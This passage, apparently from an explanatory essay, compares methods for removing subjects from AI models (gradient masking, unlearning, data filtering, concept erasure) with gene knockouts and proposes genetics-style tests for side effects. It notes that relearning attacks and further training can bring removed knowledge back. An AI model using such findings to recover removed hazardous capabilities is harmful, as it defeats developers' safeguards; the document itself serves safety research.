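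Selective Gradient Masking is a middle option. It confines a subject to a reserved part of the network during training, and the developer then deletes that part. In the models of Wybitul and colleagues, this would remove about 3% of the attention heads and 1.6% of the MLP neurons.

Wybitul and colleagues left the reserved part in place, so their fourfold reduction in damage applies to later unlearning, not deletion. Masking, like filtering, also requires the developer to choose the subject and label its texts before training. Most unlabelled articles update every weight, so if the labels miss some biology, the model can learn it outside the reserved part. The right comparison for a model after deletion is a filtered model subjected to the same relearning attack.

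Geneticists face a similar choice of timing. They can breed an animal that lacks a gene from conception, or build in a switch that deletes the gene in the adult. An animal that never had the gene may die as an embryo, or other genes may compensate throughout its growth. If the gene is deleted in the adult, much of what it did during development remains.

Unlearning resembles deleting a gene in an adult animal. The weights formed while the model was learning the target, and that structure can remain after the behaviour is gone. A model trained on filtered data never built the structure, but it can still learn the subject later because it has all its parts and lacks only the experience. It is more like an animal raised without ever meeting a predator than like a mutant.

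### Tests borrowed from genetics

Three practices from genetics would make these remedies easier to judge, and researchers have already tried parts of each.

| Practice in genetics | What it reveals | Counterpart in a model | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants that make no RNA from the gene | The effect of the loss without the compensation that RNA decay triggers | Remove a part while holding later parts at their original outputs | For backup heads in GPT-2 small |
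| Double knockouts | Parts that cover for each other | Remove two parts, or two concepts, separately and together | For attention heads, by conditional co-ablation |
| Broad trait panels | Side effects that nobody predicted | One fixed set of tests for every edited model | In separate benchmarks without a common protocol |

A researcher would apply the first test to a permanent edit by running the edited model twice, once normally and once with every part outside the edit fixed at the output it gave before the edit. A large difference between the runs would show that other parts were offsetting the edit or spreading its effects.

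The NLCE experiments contain a rough version of the second test for whole concepts. After UCE erased a single dog breed, recognition of the other breeds was 49% or 57% of normal, depending on the breed. If ten erasures did independent damage of that size, the effects would multiply and leave less than 1%, but 10.2% remained. With SPM, one erasure left about 60% and ten left 58%, although SPM also removed the ten breeds less completely. Geneticists would call these positive interactions. Much of the damage from each erasure probably falls on the same shared structure. A proper test would keep the settings and the list of retained breeds constant, and would erase pairs of breeds as well as single breeds and the full set of ten.

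A trait panel would be most useful if researchers ran it twice, right after the removal and again after harmless further training. Further training can repair side effects while also bringing back the removed concept, so a single run at either point could make a method look better than it is. The second run also needs an unedited model with the same extra training as a control, just as Szamecz and colleagues evolved normal yeast alongside their mutants.
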